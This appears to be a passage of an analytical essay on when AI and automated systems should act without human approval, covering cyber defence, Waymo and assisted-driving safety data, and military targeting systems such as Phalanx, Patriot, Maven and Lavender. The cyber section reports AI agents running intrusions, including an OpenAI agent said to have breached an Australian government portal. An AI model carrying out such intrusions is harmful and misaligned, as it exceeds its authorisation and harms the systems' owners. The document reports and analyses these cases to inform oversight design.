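Many intrusions are slow. Mandiant, another security company, found that the median time an intruder spent inside a network rose from 11 days to 14 (Positive Technologies, *M‑Trends 2026 report*, 2026). Mandiant (2026) links the rise to espionage groups and insiders who try to stay hidden. Better detection could shorten those 14 days considerably, but removing the ten minutes an analyst takes would make almost no difference.

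### Attacks run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a September 2025 operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The AI did up to 90% of the intrusion work while people supervised, according to Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). A year later, Unit 42, the research arm of the vendor Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker whose AI agents broke through a company's network in under ten hours. Unit 42 estimated that people would have needed about two weeks, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026). The methods were mostly familiar, and the main change was speed.

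In a laboratory test by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, an AI tool called ARTEX took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). The test does not show how ARTEX would perform against an up-to-date server. The FBI had warned that ARTEX could automate sophisticated attacks, and attackers reportedly used it to breach an unclassified American intelligence system, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026).

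The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used or probably used AI. The AI ran 25 of them autonomously and 67 semi-autonomously, and assisted a person in the other 197. Autonomous and semi-autonomous attacks together made up 13 of 80 attacks in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. Some of that increase may reflect more interest in reporting such cases.

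These are still a minority of all attacks. In *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, Pogorelec (2026) writes that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026, and that people still chose the targets in the documented cases. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) likewise concludes that AI has not brought a "sea change for practical defense". Defenders may need automatic responses for the fastest attacks, but they can't assume that every alert signals one.

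### Isolating a machine before asking

Automatic containment disconnects a suspicious machine from the network or suspends an account before an analyst has looked at the alert. The head of security authorises this in advance, specifying which machines the program may isolate and on what evidence. Containment keeps a real attack from spreading while an analyst investigates, and the analyst can usually reconnect the machine if the program was wrong.

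Automatic response helps most when nobody is at work. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests that companies ask whether anyone would be paged within an hour if an attack started at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Darktrace's *To be XOR not to be* describes a customer who isolated an infected device by hand a few hours after the break-in, probably because staff hadn't yet come online. Darktrace, which sells an automatic response product, says the product would have prevented the attack.

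False alarms can cancel out the benefit of acting at once. Suppose a company gets 1,002 alerts a day, of which two are real attacks and the rest are harmless. The program can act at once, while an analyst takes half an hour, and that delay adds an average of $5,000 in damage per attack. If the program catches both attacks, it saves $10,000 a day. But each machine it wrongly isolates costs $500 in lost work, so the total cost depends on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless alerts that the program mistakes for attacks.

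| False-positive rate | Machines wrongly isolated per day | Cost of those mistakes | Net gain from not waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| 1% | 10 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2% | 20 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 3% | 30 | $15,000 | −$5,000 |

The false-positive rate at which automatic action stops paying is

(real attacks × damage avoided by not waiting) / (harmless alerts × cost of a wrong isolation)

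which is 2% here. At 1%, ten of the 12 machines that the program isolates each day are healthy, yet acting at once still pays. At 3%, it loses money even though the program correctly dismisses 97% of harmless alerts.

The $5,000 includes only the damage that the half-hour wait adds, not the full cost of a break-in. If the company hired more analysts and the wait added only $1,000 of damage, the break-even rate would fall to 0.4%. At night the wait might last for hours, which would raise the rate. A company could therefore let the program isolate machines on its own at night and require approval during the day.

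The decision also depends on the machine. For a single alert, the program should act alone if the chance of a real attack is higher than

cost of a wrong isolation / (cost of a wrong isolation + damage avoided by not waiting)

For the machines in the example, the program should be at least about 9% sure of an attack before isolating one. For a server that holds a hospital's patient records, a wrong isolation might cost $60,000 and waiting during an attack might add $20,000 of damage, so the program should be at least 75% sure.

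Some holding actions do more harm than the attack. Moore and colleagues point out that Slammer was unusually easy to block because little important traffic used the same channel. If it had spread through the channel that carries web pages, blocking it could have been worse than the worm. Attackers may also make healthy machines look infected so that a company shuts down its own network. Letting the program isolate only, say, 20 machines an hour without a person's consent would reduce that risk, but a fast worm could infect many more while the program waited for approval.

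### Patches that a person can approve

AI can greatly speed up software repairs without releasing the patches itself. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year competition for AI systems that find and fix flaws in widely used software. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes per patch and cost about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java code but none of the six in C code, CyberScoop reports.

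The rules banned human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second. The competition therefore didn't test whether a reviewer would have improved the patches. A later analysis, *SoK* (2026), finds technical advances but also limitations that researchers have yet to overcome.

Companies take a median of 35 days to fix critical flaws in web applications, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*. If an AI did all that work in 45 minutes and an engineer then spent a full day approving the patch, the company would still save about 34 days. The real saving would be smaller, because a company also has to install the patch, which the AIxCC competition didn't time. But most of the saving comes from the AI writing the patch, and a company can keep that saving and still have a person approve the release.

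Waiting for approval is risky when attackers are likely to exploit a flaw before the reviewer finishes. Pogorelec reports that attackers took an average of three days to exploit serious flaws after their disclosure, and that 71% of the exploitation Rapid7 tracked came within a week. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that groups linked to China exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration. An hour's review by an engineer is fast enough in most of these cases, but waiting for a weekly committee meeting often takes too long.

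Suppose a server has a 1% chance of being attacked in each hour it goes without a patch, and 2% of the AI's patches would take the server down. If an attack and a failed patch do equal harm, and the reviewer catches every bad patch, an hour's review is worthwhile because it adds 1 percentage point of risk and removes 2. A day's review adds about 21 points, so it would be better to install the patch without review.

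Sometimes there is no patch to approve. Positive Technologies cites Mandiant's estimate that the average time to exploitation is minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically struck a week before a patch existed. (Rapid7's figure of three days covers different flaws in a later period.) Without a patch, a company can still turn off the vulnerable feature or block suspicious traffic to it. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later* that exploitation within hours is pushing companies towards such temporary measures. A program can apply them at once, which gives an engineer time to test the permanent fix.

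### Seventy-eight minutes in July 2024

Speed is more dangerous when one action reaches millions of machines. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, disrupting hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. Withdrawing the update didn't fix computers already stuck restarting. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online as of July 29, ten days later, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

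No AI chose to release the update, so the outage isn't evidence about AI's judgement. But an AI that could change every customer's machine at once could cause the same kind of failure. Requiring a person's approval might not have prevented the outage. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March, and an approver who looked only at those results would have had no reason to refuse.

A staged release would have produced new evidence. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the machines that later crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company could have stopped the release before the update reached the rest. A program can halt a release when machines stop responding. But an hour's test leaves the other 99% unprotected against a new threat for that hour. CrowdStrike has since added deployment stages and acceptance checks, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis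 Channel File 291* (2024).

### AI against AI

Security vendors often argue that AI attackers force defenders to use AI too, and CrowdStrike calls this "an AI arms race." Meyers told Columbus that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while human attackers issue dozens. In Amazon's decoy, the agent could respond in under half a second. An analyst who had to approve each countermove would fall behind almost immediately.

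This is a good argument for automatic containment, but a much weaker one for automating the other steps. Detection and investigation need fast software, but a person can still make the decision. Repairs need automatic release only when attackers are likely to strike before a reviewer can finish. Restoring systems is slow whoever approves it. If rebuilding a network takes three days, a ten-minute approval adds about 0.2%. Defenders can also avoid the need for a fast response to some attacks by updating software beforehand. Updating the outdated server in the Dutch test could have removed the flaw that ARTEX used, just as Microsoft's patch protected machines from Slammer.

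The argument for acting without an analyst is weakest for counterattacks. Once a company has isolated its own machines, it loses little by waiting to retaliate, while an automatic counterattack could easily hit the wrong target. The Slammer worm's traffic came from machines it had infected, so a program that disabled the sources would have attacked the worm's victims. An attacking AI may also have an unexpected owner. In September 2026, Australia confirmed that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website*). Automatic retaliation might have hit an American company's servers before anyone in the Australian government knew whose agent it was.

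## Driving safety: robotaxis compared with well-assisted drivers

Driverless taxis have produced some of the best safety data on AI that acts without a person. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

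| Type of crash | Average drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its figures for crashes avoided. The ranges account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for errors in the estimate for human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

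To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers divide the number of passenger vehicles in police crash records by the miles people drive in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, the researchers raise the human injury figure to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The researchers published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently with results from 56.7 million miles.

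The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, ran its own study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The researchers read the description of each crash and kept the 64 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, to compare with police records of human drivers' crashes.

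| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower | 60–75% lower |
| Crashes with a known injury | 81% lower | 68–89% lower |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 91% lower | 63–98% lower |
| Another vehicle hitting it from behind | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Side-on and angled collisions | 61% lower | 41–74% lower |
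| Crashes involving a cyclist | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The cyclist figure rests on three crashes, so it says little. Waymo's larger data set shows 86% fewer crashes that injure cyclists.

The two studies agree closely on injuries, but partly because their different choices cancel out. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets. Teoh and colleagues do neither, but they also leave out minor incidents on Waymo's side. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still 55% below the lower human figure, and that comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts minor injuries only for Waymo.

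*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that human drivers have with those of driverless cars from every reporting company. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. Most of Waymo's rivals publish little or nothing about their mileage, so the paper can't show how often the cars crash, and the evidence for lower crash rates applies only to Waymo.

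Some of the reduction in injuries comes from robotaxis driving with nobody inside to hurt, rather than from better driving. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. This can't explain most of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much.

Empty cars also add traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile a passenger would have driven, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a 64% reduction per trip, which is still large. The fairest comparison would be with human taxis, which also drive empty between passengers, but Waymo says no public data exist for them.

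### A better driver to compare with

IIHS head David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars have proved safer than people "on a limited scale", and notes that human drivers are sometimes impaired, drowsy or inattentive. Teoh and colleagues likewise distinguish between how people actually drive and how well they could drive. Measuring the gain from removing the driver requires a comparison with a person driving a car that has the best available assistance.

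The nearest thing to a comparison of robotaxis with well-assisted drivers uses insurance claims. Waymo reports that in a study of 25 million miles, which it worked on with the reinsurer Swiss Re, its robotaxis had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from the 2018–2021 model years, which had more safety features. So for every 100 claims that average drivers had, drivers of newer cars had about 80 and Waymo had 8. Newer cars closed about 20 points of the 92-point gap, or 11 to 29 allowing for rounding. Some of those 20 points may reflect who buys new cars. Many of those cars also lacked the best assistance now available.

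Another way to estimate the effect is to start with the 1,024 injury crashes expected of average drivers and subtract the number each safety feature might prevent.

| Feature | Assumed effect | Injury crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking for vehicles ahead | Halves the roughly 85 crashes in which the car hits the vehicle ahead | 42 |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Prevents 27% of 93 pedestrian crashes, as in IIHS research | 25 |
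| Stability control | Little extra effect, since US rules have required it on new cars since the 2012 model year | About 0 |
| Impairment detection | Prevents a tenth of the remaining crashes | 96 |
| **All four** | | **163** |

Drivers with all four features would have about 861 injury crashes, compared with Waymo's 183. The features would close about 19% of the gap, which is similar to the estimate from insurance claims. The braking figures overstate the benefit because some cars in the comparison already have automatic braking. The figure for impairment detection is a guess. Drunk drivers are involved in roughly 30% of American road deaths but a much smaller share of injuries, so detecting them would do more to prevent deaths than the injury figures in this table indicate. In 2021 Congress told regulators to require such technology in new cars, but the regulators missed their 2024 deadline.

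Even if assistance halved every type of crash, assisted drivers would still have 512 injury crashes. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo avoids, assistance would then account for 512 and removing the driver for the other 329. On this evidence, Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than people driving with today's assistance would.

Waymo's safety margin over assisted drivers varies greatly by type of crash. Its rate of crashes into the vehicle ahead is 91% lower than human drivers'. Automatic braking cuts these crashes by about 50%, so a driver can get more than half of Waymo's gain from automatic braking alone. But nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoids are collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 15 of these, and average drivers would have had 404. Waymo says current driver assistance does not significantly reduce them.

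Nobody has directly compared a fleet of robotaxis with people who have all of these features on the same streets. The closest substitute for a good driver is NIEON, Waymo's computer model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. Waymo's researchers base its reaction times on people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began (*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, 2022).

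*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano et al., 2026) compared simulations of Waymo's system and a model of an attentive driver in 16 dangerous situations from reconstructed fatal crashes, in which another road user created the danger. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the attentive driver prevented 10 and cut the risk by 84%. Constant attention therefore provided about nine-tenths of the risk reduction that Waymo's system achieved, although the remaining risk was more than twice as high for the attentive driver.

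This is a small study by the company whose product it tests, and no real person can stay that attentive on every trip. But a computer can watch the road constantly while a person drives. If the same system stepped in when the driver failed to react, it might provide much of Waymo's advantage in such emergencies without removing the driver.

### Guardian and Chauffeur

Toyota Research Institute has worked on two uses of the same driving technology. With Chauffeur, the system drives the whole trip. With Guardian, the person drives, and the system monitors the road and briefly brakes or steers when it predicts a crash. Comparing their crash rates would measure the safety gain from removing the human driver almost perfectly, because the sensors and software could be identical and only the driver's role would change. No such comparison exists for public roads.

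The case for Guardian depends on how little time the machine needs. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles an hour) and can slow by 7 metres per second every second.

| | Person brakes | Machine brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.5 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Distance before braking starts | 45 metres | 6 metres |
| Braking distance | 64 metres | 64 metres |
| Total | 109 metres | 70 metres |

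If a lorry drops its load 80 metres ahead, the machine stops 10 metres short of it, while the person hits it at about 20 metres per second. A warning would help little, since the person would still have to react to it. The machine must therefore act alone for just over a second, until the person could have started braking, but this doesn't show that it must also drive for the 20 minutes before the emergency.

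But some crashes are easier to prevent earlier. Driving at 25 metres per second would have cut the same person's stopping distance to 82 metres, which is most of the reduction that the machine's faster reaction provides. Chauffeur can keep to a safe speed for the whole trip and slow down before a junction with a poor view. To do the same, Guardian would have to overrule the driver's choice of speed long before any crash was likely. A speed limiter could provide some of this control while the person kept driving, though many drivers might switch it off if they could.

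Guardian also has to avoid intervening when nothing is wrong. Waymo estimates that an average driver has an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. If Guardian braked needlessly once every 10,000 miles, it would do so about 26 times for each injury crash it could prevent, and hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Designers can reduce these mistakes by making the system wait until a crash is almost certain, but the car then has less room to stop. Chauffeur can brake needlessly too, but it plans the car's next move itself, whereas Guardian has to predict whether the driver is about to turn away from danger.

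### Handing control back

Carmakers already sell a compromise in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches and takes over if needed. The person is the emergency backup, which is the reverse of Guardian. As Bainbridge warned, people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In these cars, they may have only a second or two to notice a failure.

In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars. They found little evidence that it prevented crashes, whereas automatic braking has a clear benefit. Partial automation may make a long drive less tiring, but the driver still has to watch the road, so it doesn't free any of their time.

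Some more advanced systems let drivers look away until the car alerts them to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that people took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 81 metres in that time. People took longer when holding a phone or other device. The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took, and a driver may touch the wheel before understanding what is happening.

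The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, which many countries outside the United States apply, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond in ordinary handovers. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop on its own. It must also handle sudden emergencies itself. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 300 metres in ten seconds, and it has to drive safely without help for that whole distance. A car that can do this no longer relies on the person to prevent an immediate crash. The person's job is to continue the trip when the car reaches conditions it can't handle.

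Having a person monitor a driverless system can be less safe than either letting the person drive or using a mature system with no driver. In a hypothetical example, a person driving has 4 crashes per million miles, and a mature driverless car has 1. A less capable system would have 20 if unsupervised, but its maker sells it because a person will be watching. If the monitor prevents 75% of those crashes, 5 remain, one more than if the person had driven. The monitor would have to prevent 80% to match an ordinary driver and 95% to match the mature driverless car.

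Teoh and colleagues recall a crash that shows how this can go wrong. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety operator sat behind the wheel. American investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the operator to act in an emergency.

### What only an empty driver's seat can provide

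Several benefits of driverless cars do depend on removing the driver:

- A person who is blind, too young to drive or too ill can travel alone. Guardian can't help them, because it needs someone to drive.
- A passenger can work or sleep. A person who must watch the road or be ready to take over can do much less.
- A drunk or exhausted person can get home without driving. An ignition lock also keeps them from driving, but leaves them stranded.
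- A car can travel to its next passenger, or to a charger, with nobody in it.

A human taxi driver can already provide the first three, so for the passenger only the driver changes. Compared with a taxi, a robotaxi frees the driver's time and avoids the mistakes that a tired or distracted driver might make. Someone who would otherwise drive gains free time even if the robotaxi is no safer than they are.

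Driverless cars can still get help from people. When a Waymo car meets a situation it can't interpret, it can contact a remote assistant, who gives it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a lane is closed. The car keeps control of the steering and brakes. This reverses an advisory design, because the person advises and the AI decides. Teoh and colleagues note that the federal crash data don't distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person controls the car from a distance.

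Remote assistance works when the car can wait for an answer. If an assistant takes 15 seconds to respond, the car can stop before a confusing road sign and wait, but it has to react to a child running into the street without help. One assistant can serve many cars because each needs help only occasionally. Waymo credits remote assistance with helping it to expand safely. Its crash record comes from cars that had people available to help, so it doesn't show how the cars would perform without them.

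A remote assistant is also less able than a driver to notice what the sensors miss. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. A person at the wheel would probably have got out to look before moving. Cruise stopped its driverless operations that October.

A car must also recognise that it needs help before it can ask for it. On November 5, 2026, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on a California freeway, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Another Waymo had tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Six days later, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city but kept testing there with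 specialists behind the wheel. The company said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't show whether the ban was justified, because the comparison excludes freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so results from past miles may not apply to its current cars. Waymo made corrections after similar incidents in May, but its cars still drove into construction zones. A software fault that sends one Waymo into a closed lane can do the same to every car in the fleet, unlike a single human driver's mistake.

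## Military targeting: missile defence, strike planning and jammed drones

People lose control of weapons for different reasons, although advocates of autonomous weapons often use missile defence to argue for letting machines choose targets in general. A warship under missile attack has no time to wait for a human decision, unlike a robotaxi, which can stop and wait for a remote assistant when it can't interpret a road sign. People planning a strike have hours or days, and AI mostly speeds up their search for targets. A jammed drone may have time to spare, but its operator can't reach it.

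### Seconds to stop a missile

An anti-ship missile flies just above the waves, so the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its journey. The distance in kilometres at which radar can first see it is about

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, that is 27.6 km.

| | Missile at 300 metres per second | Missile at 850 metres per second |
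|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to the ship | 92 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Time to cover the last 1.5 km | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

Suppose the crew needs 10 seconds to confirm that the radar contact is real, 30 to make sure it isn't a friendly aircraft and 10 to decide, and the ship's own missile needs 20 to launch and reach its target, for a total of 70 seconds. By the time-budget test used for trading, a person can approve the shot at the slower missile with 22 seconds to spare, but doesn't have time to approve the shot at the faster one. Several missiles arriving together would use up those 22 seconds.

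The last 1.5 km is roughly the effective range of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence. No crew could approve each burst in five seconds, so nearly all the benefit of automatic fire at that range comes from removing the human. In its automatic mode, Phalanx searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it hit. US officials told CNN that the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx in January 2024 against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

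People still decide when to turn on the automatic mode, and they can be wrong to leave it off or to turn it on. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx gun was on standby, although the ship's structure may have blocked the gun's view anyway. In 1991 the Phalanx on USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at decoys that the battleship USS Missouri had launched, and hit the Missouri.

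A navy can also give the crew more time by using airborne radar. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres up could detect the same missile 235 km away, which gives the crew 13 minutes against the slower missile and more than four and a half against the faster one. Ships don't always have such an aircraft overhead, but when they do, a person can approve the first shots and leave Phalanx to shoot at whatever gets through.

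### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On April 2, another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. US Central Command's investigation found that a Patriot unit had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile.

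The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado found several failures that reinforced each other:

- The Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the criteria for that category were too broad.
- The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly probably had a fault.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the full picture of the airspace.
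- The crew's training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

The crew had about a minute to decide. That was enough time to refuse, but most of what they knew about the aircraft came from the system they were supposed to check. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

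The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, but that Iraq had fired few missiles while the coalition flew many aircraft. There were about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate was dangerous. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise four false alarms for every ten enemy missiles.

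The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It still recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. This is compatible with the case for Phalanx, because a battery can fire automatically during a heavy attack and require approval when friendly aircraft are nearby and few missiles are coming. A link to the wider air picture would have helped the crew more than another instruction to be careful, since it would have given them separate evidence.

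### Finding targets faster

Before a planned strike, people gather intelligence, identify possible targets, check what is near them, choose a weapon for each and seek a commander's approval. AI can speed up nearly all of these steps without firing a weapon.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sensors and helps officers select targets. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that an Army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made Maven a formal programme with its own place in the budget, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for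 Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

One targeting officer estimated that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, according to Katrina Manson's 2024 Bloomberg report, *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. Manson also reported that people in the corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's algorithms. The AI therefore made the officers faster even though it was less accurate than they were. Removing the officers at that point would have lowered accuracy, though the algorithms have probably improved since.

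Approval also takes little time compared with the rest of a campaign. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran in 2026. At 80 an hour, or 45 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in 12.5 hours. At half an hour each, the work would take 500 hours, or 63 officers on eight-hour shifts, which an air force that can launch 1,000 strikes in a day can supply. A 45-second approval uses less than a tenth of the time available to strike even a missile launcher that drives away after ten minutes.

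Almost all the speed gained from systems like Maven therefore comes from their advice. The danger is that commanders will approve targets so quickly that the review is too short to catch anything. Going from 30 to 80 approvals an hour cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

More time is not enough if the reviewer sees only the data that misled the AI. According to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in the first days of the Iran war after labelling it a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Nothing in that account shows that an AI chose the school, and a human planner with the same outdated label could have made the same mistake. A recent satellite image might have exposed the error.

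### Twenty seconds per name

The most detailed allegations about review times concern Lavender, an Israeli system. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account:

- Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants.
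- The army knew from a sample that about 10% of its identifications were wrong.
- Early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

The Israeli military disputed this, telling the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts may differ partly because one describes the rules and the other describes what officers did under pressure. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the records of individual decisions.

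If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target was male could catch only the women among them, and it gave the officers no evidence of whether a man was a militant. The officers could have refused any name, so this was formally an approval design, but it worked like full delegation in deciding which men were militants.

Spending only 20 seconds on each name was a choice. At that pace, 37,000 names take 206 hours. A hundred analysts could have divided the list, spent an hour on each name and finished in 46 eight-hour days, and most of these targets would still have been in Gaza. Some would have moved in the meantime, and a commander might consider that unacceptable, but it is a much weaker reason for speed than a missile five seconds from a ship.

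Aviv Kochavi, Israel's military chief of staff until 2023, described the same increase in volume with another system. He told the news site Ynet that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. Producing targets faster moved the bottleneck to the people checking them, as Amdahl's law predicts. An army can respond by adding reviewers, attacking fewer targets or checking each one less. Only checking less removes the human in practice, and an army can do that without announcing a change of policy.

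### Drones that lose their link

CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most depend on a radio link to an operator, which jamming, hills and distance can cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons could operate where communications fail, and this is their main attraction for many armies.

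The link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low or comes close to the target's own jammer. Suppose a drone is flying at 25 metres per second and its operator loses the video feed 500 metres from a tank, with 20 seconds left to fly. The operator has already chosen the tank and could easily steer the rest of the way if the link worked, so human reaction time isn't the problem.

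Final-approach guidance solves this by letting the drone hold its aim on the object the operator marked. In an earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and results will depend on the weather and the jamming. If they are roughly right, raising the success rate from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to about 1.3.

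Some of this gain is available with a person in control throughout. Since 2024 both sides have flown drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The operator sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last second. The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and usually limits the drone to a few tens of kilometres. Within that range, a drone that guides itself for the last 20 seconds improves on a cable drone by much less than the jump from 15% to 75%. Beyond that range, removing the operator may provide most of the benefit.

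Holding an aim on a target that an operator has chosen differs from choosing the target. With final-approach guidance, the operator's view of the tank is 20 seconds out of date at impact. In that time a civilian could walk up to the tank, or the drone could lose it behind smoke and lock onto a car. A drone that searches alone for 20 minutes after losing its link covers 30 km, and nobody has looked at the target it attacks. It has to recognise a military truck among the vehicles it passes, including trucks that soldiers have abandoned or that families are using to escape.

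| What the drone does after the link fails | What the person has decided |
|---|---|
| Returns or lands | That it should not attack |
| Continues towards a marked target | Which object to attack |
| Searches an area for a type of target | Where to search, for what and for how long |

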